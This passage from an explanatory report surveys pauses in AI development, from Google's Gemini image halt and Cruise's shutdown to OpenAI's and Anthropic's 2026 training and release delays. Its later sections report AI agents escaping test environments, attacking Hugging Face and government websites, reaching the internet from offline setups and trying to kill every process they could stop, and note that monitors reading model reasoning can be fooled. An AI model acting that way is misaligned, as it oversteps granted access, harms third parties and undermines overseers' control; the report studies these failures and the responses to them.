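Michigan Public (2024) reported that Pichai told staff the failure was "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, more evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, six months after suspending it, at first only in English and only for users of the Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions. Google's *New in Gemini* said the company had improved its test sets and carried out red-teaming. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people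 or any images of children.

This is a clear case of a large company pausing for testing and then returning with a staged release. Google gave up little by pausing, because the rest of Gemini stayed available. It published no test results with the announcement, and the feature came back with a new image model, Imagen 3. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the six months Google spent testing and how much it spent waiting for the new model.

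There is no comparable public account from 2025 or 2026 of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI's owner, SpaceX, overruling its own AI researchers to get more testing. (Amazon's warning about Fable 5 concerned another company's model.) One of them may have done so without it becoming public yet. The fullest account of Google's refusal to release Meena appeared about three years afterwards, once the researchers had left and former colleagues were willing to talk. A similar decision made in 2026 might not become public until the end of the decade.

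### The Cruise crash and the halt

General Motors (GM) bought most of Cruise, a self-driving car company, in 2016. By 2023 it owned about 80 per cent, and its executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, but it mostly let Cruise's managers run the business. Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers for *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*. Some thought the driverless taxis had gone into service too early. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before it began charging for rides in 2022, but several agreed that its priority in 2023 was to expand.

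On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software classed the crash as a side collision, so the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her severely.

Safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer replied that the data did not justify it. The next day, Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and internet problems kept some of them from seeing it properly. In early 2024, Cruise published the findings of a law firm it had hired. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government.

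California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its order said that Cruise had hindered the department's work and put the public at risk by leaving out the dragging (California DMV). The suspension had no set length, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the United States, and in mid-November it also took cars with a human at the wheel off the roads. This pause went well beyond the state's order, and Cruise called it voluntary, though GM controlled its board.

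| Date | Driving on public roads |
|---|---|
| Late October 2023 | Only cars with a human at the wheel |
| Mid-November 2023 | None |
| April 2024 | Human drivers map streets in Phoenix |
| May 2024 | Cars drive themselves in Phoenix, with a safety driver at the wheel |
| June 2024 | The same in Dallas |
| October 2024 | In some Houston tests, the safety driver moves to the passenger seat but can still stop the car |
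| December 2024 | GM ends funding for the taxi service |

Engineering consultants traced the dragging mainly to the software misclassifying the crash. Cruise quickly fixed the fault, issuing corrected software in November 2023, and spent the rest of the halt replacing managers, winning back regulators' trust and repeating tests. Cruise (2024) described its return to manual driving as a step towards resuming driverless service. In May 2024, the company said it would expand supervised driving only as the cars met preset safety benchmarks (Cruise, 2024).

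GM used its powers as owner much more freely after the crash than before it. Vogt resigned, nearly all the other senior managers left, and GM's head of legal affairs became co-president. A new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any step towards a relaunch, even putting human-driven cars on the street. Few AI developers have publicly given a safety official powers that broad. But GM also dismissed about 900 people, nearly a quarter of the staff, and cut Cruise's yearly budget by $1 billion, so Cruise had to pass its new tests with much less money.

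### How a pause became a closure

Mathews (2024) reported in October 2024, in *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*, that GM had said Cruise would return to driverless service "based on safety and other criteria". Seven weeks later, GM stopped funding the service. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention safety. The company moved Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance features for private cars, expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and took a $0.5 billion charge for the decision (GM, 2025).

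Legal costs were too small to be the reason. Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. It also faced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, under a federal order published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and offered a California regulator another $112,500. The total was less than $14 million, about what Cruise lost every three days in the third quarter of 2024.

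Cruise's losses had fallen to $435 million that quarter, from $791 million in the same quarter of 2023, just before the crash. So the halt didn't make Cruise more expensive to run, at least after the budget cuts, but it did take away the growth that might have justified the expense. Cruise had planned to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025, but it was earning almost nothing while its rival, Alphabet's Waymo, moved into new cities.

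GM might have given up on Cruise even without the crash. It had already put more than $10 billion into the company, and Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned similar plans. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, still found it hard to ignore the crash as a cause, and quoted a consultant who thought Cruise could have built a large fleet but was a long way from making a profit. Most likely, the halt brought forward a decision that GM might have put off for years if Cruise's taxis had still been carrying passengers.

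Cruise had to pass safety tests before it could restart, but passing them was not enough. An owner that suspends a project can also reconsider whether to keep funding it, and its decision may depend on what rivals did during the pause. Managers who understand this have a reason to resist even a short pause, especially if their unit loses money and its owner can do without it. An AI laboratory whose models run its owner's main products is at less risk of losing its funding.

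### Bing's test in India

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and wanted its technology for Bing. Microsoft later cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed. But Microsoft had already tried an early version on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

The partner wanted to go ahead with the test, but OpenAI had advised against it, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site summarising a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

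In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". It later denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had included GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi treated the New Yorker's reporting as confirmation of a story already circulating about the missing approval.

Microsoft's tests in India might have given it a useful warning before it launched the new Bing in February 2023. Shortly after the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier. Microsoft limited the length of conversations only after the launch. However, it had tested more than one model in India, so the complaints there may not have been about GPT-4.

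Nobody has published a full explanation of why Microsoft skipped the review. It was racing to challenge Google in search, so commercial pressure is the most likely reason, though some staff may have thought a small trial didn't count as a release. A partner's veto is weak if the other company can deploy without its knowledge and is too important to punish. The joint board could only review what the companies brought to it, and Microsoft could run the model on its own service without asking. OpenAI could have objected more forcefully afterwards, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

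### Virus research and the missing AI case

There is no public record of a grant-maker or government agency requiring a developer to pause an AI system as a condition of funding. The best-documented pause by a funder was in virology. On 17 October 2014, after safety failures at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities.

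The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. U.S. Government (2014) defined the forbidden work as projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. Testing natural strains could continue unless it was likely to have either effect. Computer modelling and work that produced no infectious virus could also continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

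The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected. It wrote to ask the lead scientists to judge whether the pause applied to their work, then discussed the details with them. According to official answers to researchers' questions (U.S. Government, 2014), work under contract had to stop, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to stop. The government also asked privately funded scientists to stop, though it did not control their funding.

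Two bodies had to weigh the risks and benefits before funding could resume. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, would draft recommendations. The National Research Council, part of the US national academies, would hold public meetings where scientists could respond. The review was also meant to compare the experiments with safer ways to gain the same knowledge. The advisory board began work within days, according to its minutes (NSABB 2014).

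Scientists disagreed about the pause. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news", but the pause surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Supporters of the experiments argued that they helped scientists spot dangerous natural strains early and develop vaccines and drugs. Some virologists complained that the definition of the research covered was too broad. Ordinary mice do not easily catch MERS, for example, so researchers testing treatments may adapt the virus to infect them. That can make the virus more harmful to a mammal and so bring the work under the pause, even if the aim is to find a cure.

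Officials expected to finish in less than a year, with six months for the review and three for writing the policy. The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* had noted at the start that the pause would continue until the executive branch adopted a new policy, so delay by officials prolonged it. Scientists could ask for an exemption, but they could not end the pause by showing that their own experiments were safe.

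An agency that tried the same with AI would have less information about the risks. Virologists describe their experiments when they apply for money, so NIH could identify the risky ones in advance. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a funder would have to make later instalments depend on tests.

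## Case histories: developers that halted their own work

An AI developer that halts its own work decides what has to change before it resumes and whether the changes are good enough. When the US government paused virus research, by contrast, officials decided when it could restart. Until 2026, AI developers that halted their own work mostly postponed releases, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training as well.

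### Delays before 2026

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months it published three larger versions while it and outside researchers watched for misuse. The last of these was the full model, released in November, and by then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and developers have faced the same accusation over later halts.

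Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up a race between developers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the public could already use comparable chatbots.

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although the model was about to launch and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarised a Bloomberg report. The concern was narrow enough to test in a few days, which probably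 made it easier for Amodei to agree.

OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 in the summer of 2025. The second time, in July, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed more safety checks because it could not take the model back once it was out, the Russian news site Rambler reported. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could do with the published weights. The copy stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and the company released the model in early August.

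### Mythos, February to June 2026

Mythos is the model Anthropic is known to have held back longest since the first Claude. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public learned of the hold only in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was too risky for general release, so the evidence for the earlier months is Amodei's own statement.

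The hold ended in June, when Fable 5 launched with strict misuse classifiers. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch.

Amodei's claim about the lost lead is plausible because, by late June, OpenAI had a model that a source described as "Mythos-like". In February, the month the hold began, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally, which might have forced it to stop. It still chose to delay a release for four months.

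### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models broke out of an isolated test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

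The model most responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. Delaying its public release would have made no difference, because the danger arose during testing. OpenAI switched the prototype off, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company later concluded from its own experiments that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

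Other developers found similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in August and Google disclosed three in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Unlike OpenAI, none of these three companies is known to have stopped training because of such an incident.

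### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI halted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It soon provided a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked the jobs one by one. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Earlier that week, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

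Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically over cyber risks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos for much the same reason, but it delayed only the release, not development.

By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many other jobs involving Astra also remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment research first, so the halt interrupted that work for less time than the rest.

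### What changed before the August restart

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It had strengthened the barriers around jobs that run model-written code, cut back internet connections and used its own models to attack the new defences. Its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest, now covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

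The monitoring system was meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Part of the system reads a model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to the model's goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

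On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and argued that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release. When OpenAI tested whether users could get round Astra's training to obtain help with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch misuse that Astra let through.

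OpenAI also built a test from the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken out. Each model ran without its usual cyber safeguards and had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

That is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested. The results also concerned the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release. The run it had restarted four days earlier was training future versions, which it could not yet test.

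### The second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model working on a search task got onto the internet from a supposedly offline environment and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and decided not to resume training the model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other tool use.

The incident was much less serious than July's, but it undermined the company's argument that its research was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quoted OpenAI's admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. There may have been more to the incident, since the research group Transluce reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

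OpenAI said it would restart after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. It resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. On 23 October it announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards justified restoring that access. Its agents would practise on a stored collection of web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

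OpenAI had already cut its training systems' outside connections after July to a few, for purposes such as logging. When it used AI agents to attack the services that relied on these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

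At least some of this testing seems to have continued after the restart. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI therefore restarted after dealing with the known gap and did not wait for testers to stop finding new ones, which might never have happened. The internet ban was a more lasting safeguard than the pause because it also limits what a model can do through a gap that nobody has found yet.

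OpenAI also made any future halt faster. By November, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and models that persist

While training was still on hold, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, the company's annual developer conference opened the next day, so OpenAI gave up an obvious occasion to launch the model.

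Persistence is useful in an agent that must work for hours, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for a way around whatever is stopping it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another halt over the same problem. OpenAI paused access for a small number of employees who were using a model designed for long tasks, because the model had begun to fail in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

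In one case, IT Brief New Zealand reported, the model responded to some stuck programs by trying to shut down everything it had permission to stop on that part of the system. The command timed out before taking effect. OpenAI used such failures to design new tests, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and, over the next several weeks, saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

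OpenAI discovered what was wrong with that model only by letting staff use it. This supports the company's argument for starting with a few users, but it also means that a model can pass all its planned tests and its developer may still have to pause later. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra did not explain how far the model had fallen short or what result would be good enough, so outsiders knew about the delay but could not judge whether it was long enough.

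### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described three restrictions that apply to different stages of a model's life cycle. Many headlines reduced them to a single delay.

| Restriction | What it stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for the next model, from November to January at the earliest | Sales of existing models and research with them | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
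| Release hold | General release of some new frontier models | Sales of models already released | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
| 14-day wait | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety research with the new model | After 14 days |

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted to raise its standard of security and alignment first. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Both of OpenAI's training pauses, by contrast, followed a breakout. The security work is meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, so the company has a reason to finish it before those weights exist.

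Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It was also using highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

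The release hold and the 14-day wait address different dangers. Better misuse classifiers would make it harder for customers to get help with an attack, but would do little about a model that helps build its successor too quickly for people to check the results. The wait gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei called the wait an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer one.

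Amodei does not support a general halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would know it had reached that point.

### Whether the halts were voluntary

No official is known to have ordered any of the 2026 halts described here. But a company can halt work because it expects an order, a lawsuit or a staff revolt if it doesn't.

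| Halt | Pressure at the time | Does "voluntary" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | Anthropic's plan to sell shares, which favoured an earlier release | Yes |
| OpenAI's summer halts | The attack on Hugging Face, the staff letter, a new federal review process, and OpenAI's own safety framework | Only partly |
| OpenAI's second pause | A second breakout, and disclosures that its agents had attacked government websites | Only partly |
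| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' objections, and a White House meeting the next day | Yes, though staff pressed for it |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Public warnings from staff, and the coming share sale | Yes |

OpenAI's summer halts were the least voluntary. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, continuing without the safeguards in its own framework would also have risked violating California's SB 53.

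A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release. OpenAI may simply have been cooperating, but it had good reason to act before anyone ordered it to, because officials had shown in June that they could take Anthropic's models off the market within hours.

The pressure grew in September. According to Kahn, it emerged in the days before OpenAI announced its second pause that the company's agents had attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked ChatGPT users' private images. By late October, the White House had directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. The directive followed similar behaviour by Claude, so Anthropic faced the same demand.

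The postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute. OpenAI's researchers had concerns about the model, and these explain the delay better than the company's meeting with President Trump the day after the announcement, which doesn't account for the researchers' objections. The timing was convenient, though, and the meeting may have affected when and how OpenAI announced the delay.

Two of the most obvious pressures on Anthropic came too late to cause its pretraining delay. The company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, three weeks before California sued OpenAI and before critics published their statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Earlier pressure could have contributed. In September, a researcher resigned with a public warning about the race, and Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Keeping Anthropic at full speed after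 that essay would have been awkward for him.

The share sale put pressure on Anthropic both to release models and to pause. Investors wanted new models, but a theft of the company's model weights or a serious accident just before the sale could have been disastrous. The pause was voluntary, though it was probably in Anthropic's interest as well as the public's.

### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches complained that outsiders cannot check the original start date, and pointed out that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. It also objected that Anthropic had presented the delay to investors as a business risk before the share sale and to the public as safety leadership afterwards.

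Meanwhile, Anthropic kept launching products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concluded that the models Anthropic needed to sell had arrived on schedule and that only a training run nobody could see had been delayed. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to consider the delay very costly.

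Anthropic may also have had a less flattering reason for the delay, because it had been short of computing power. Starting a huge training run in January instead of November would have left more chips for customers while the company waited for extra capacity from SpaceXAI. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing Anthropic's plans.

Warnings about danger can also advertise a model. OpenAI's announcement justifying Astra's delay also reported that the model had scored 100 per cent on a test of its ability to exploit software flaws. A bank or an army might see that score as a reason to use the model.

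### The reply

Even Tech Trenches accepts, because of the prospectus, that Anthropic moved something. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that critics were overlooking the other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, particularly that Anthropic was taking a significant number of researchers off capabilities work. Former colleagues and job applicants would probably notice if that were untrue.

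Anthropic's autumn launches are consistent with a real training delay, because the company had already trained those models and a delay to pretraining can affect only later ones. Anthropic depends on new models for most of its revenue, so a late successor could be expensive. But most of that cost would come well after the share sale, so the delay is a weaker sign of commitment than holding back Mythos, a finished model that Anthropic could have sold immediately.

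OpenAI's halts are harder to dismiss as marketing because the company had to admit embarrassing failures to explain them. In its lawsuit, California later cited OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents. A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced a pause without disclosing so much that could be used against it in court. OpenAI might have had to disclose some of the incidents anyway, because outside researchers or the organisations its agents attacked could have gone public first.

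Amodei doesn't deny that restraint can be good publicity. He wants developers to compete in a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and its rivals copy it to keep up. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. On this view, a halt has to be visible to influence anyone, so publicity is part of its purpose. But if nobody could check the halt, publicity would reward the company for claiming to be careful, whether or not it was.

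The halts were probably real, since the companies described them in some detail and a false account would have been risky. But the developers chose what to stop, for how long, and what counted as enough improvement, and outsiders could check little of this at the time.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models during the halts. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after the September breakout at OpenAI, while OpenAI's most capable models were still unavailable. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one ranked first on an independent index of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reported. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei most wants to slow.

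These launches don't prove that rivals ignored the halts. Developers finish most of the work on a model well before releasing it, so a rival that slowed its training in response might not show it for months. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic could delay a model by six weeks and still make more progress over the year than it had the year before.

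Developers have more readily copied measures that don't delay their work. After Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI made a similar commitment, though thezvi thought both companies had fallen short of what they promised. By early December, no other frontier developer was known to have followed Anthropic in delaying pretraining without an incident prompting the delay.

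## How long the delays lasted and how markets reacted

The 2026 halts with known start and end dates lasted from about a week to about four months. The longest was Anthropic's delay of Mythos, which no official is known to have demanded. The two halts that the US government caused lasted 13 and 19 days.

| What was stopped | Who pressed for it | Start | End | Days | Test results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
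| General release of Mythos | No known outside pressure | February | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 101–128 | Some benchmark scores |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after release | Commerce Department, after Amazon's warning | 12 June | 1 July (Mythos 5 for some US organisations: 26 June) | 19 (14) | Anthropic's figures on the repair |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | Yes, in a system card |
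| Staff access to OpenAI's model for long tasks | OpenAI, after failures in use | Before 20 July | Not published | Unknown | Failures described |
| OpenAI research jobs that ran code or could reach the internet | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | Job by job | Varied | Some, on 1 September |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models for release | OpenAI, after the same attack | Late July | By 18 August | 14 | Some, on 1 September |
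| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, after the same attack | Not published | 28 August | At least 10 | Some, on 1 September |
| Astra work below OpenAI's new security standard | OpenAI, under its safety framework | 7 August | Job by job | Varied | Some, on 1 September |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's strongest models | OpenAI, after a second breakout | 20–25 September | 1 October | 6–11 | Security findings, on 23 October |
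| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | 28 September | Cancelled | No end | Faults described, no scores |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No known outside demand | November | January at the earliest | At least 42 | None announced |
| General release of some newer Anthropic models | No known outside demand | Not published | When misuse classifiers improve | Unknown | None announced |

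OpenAI's summer halts overlapped, so their lengths can't be added together.

Customers could see when Fable 5 became unavailable, when it returned, and when GPT-5.6 was released. Only the developers can confirm the dates for training and internal use, including the start of the Mythos hold, the start and end of OpenAI's two-week pause, and the November date on which Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining.

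A developer's statement can leave the date of a pause unclear. For the summer halt, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives 20 July as the day OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on. For September, IANS quoted OpenAI as saying that it stopped one run and "subsequently" decided on the wider pause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, so the wider pause began at some point in the five days between the stopped run and the disclosure.

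Starting that halt also took time. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to check the most serious alerts.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra has no end date because OpenAI cancelled the planned October release. The company hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. On the day the news came out, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its guardrails. OpenAI's researchers had raised their concerns before then.

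### The delays and the developers' lead

WPXI reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. The table uses three months for "a few months".

| Delay | Share of a three-month lead over US rivals | Share of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese rivals |
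|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 13 days | 14% | 4–7% |
| Fable 5, 19 days | 21% | 5–10% |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 42 days | 46% | 12–23% |
| Mythos, 101–128 days | 111–141% | 28–70% |

On these figures, the Mythos hold could have used up Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI, more than the "significant chunk" Amodei spoke of losing. The other delays were small compared with the gap with Chinese developers, though they would add up for a developer that pauses several times a year.

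The percentages are closer to upper limits than to estimates, because a developer can keep training its next model while a finished one waits for release. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues during the pretraining delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A lead also shrinks only if rivals keep going, though some did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with an acceleration at Meta.

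Amodei estimated the size of the lead himself, and a short lead makes a six-week delay look like a larger sacrifice. A developer that is clearly ahead can also use its lead to work on safety. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, about three months, unless a competitor caught up sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later.

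### Ordinary testing time

A halt adds to a developer's normal testing time, which seems to have shrunk. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and OpenAI released it about seven months later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, giving some testers less than a week with its forthcoming o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

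OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, because computers can run thousands of short tests overnight, but automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to look for.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the report, required safeguards before the company released its riskier models. The length of any resulting delay depends on how quickly a developer can meet that condition.

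The figures for GPT-5.6 are harder to convert into days. OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses, according to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. Its automated attacks used 700,000 hours of chip time, which could have taken about a month on 1,000 chips or about three days on 10,000.

Outside users give a better idea of the gap between a usable model and its release. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」一般提供開始、AI活用を次の段階へ* (2026) includes two posts from 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6's general release. Dan Shipper of the media company Every said his staff had been testing the model for about a month, and Pietro Schirano of the design company MagicPath said he had used it for "months". If Shipper is right, the 13 days the government added were less than half the gap. However, these users were trying out a product and may have had earlier versions of it.

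The June executive order allowed the government up to 30 days for its review, but officials cleared GPT-5.6 in less than half that time, even with the additional tests that Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* described.

Faster releases leave less time for long tests. OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a model tested for six months would be several versions out of date when it reached the public. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which was not a release test, lasted 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's two autumn launches were 48 days apart. In November, OpenAI said its new safety requirements were slowing its releases, but it did not say by how much.

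### What an event study measures

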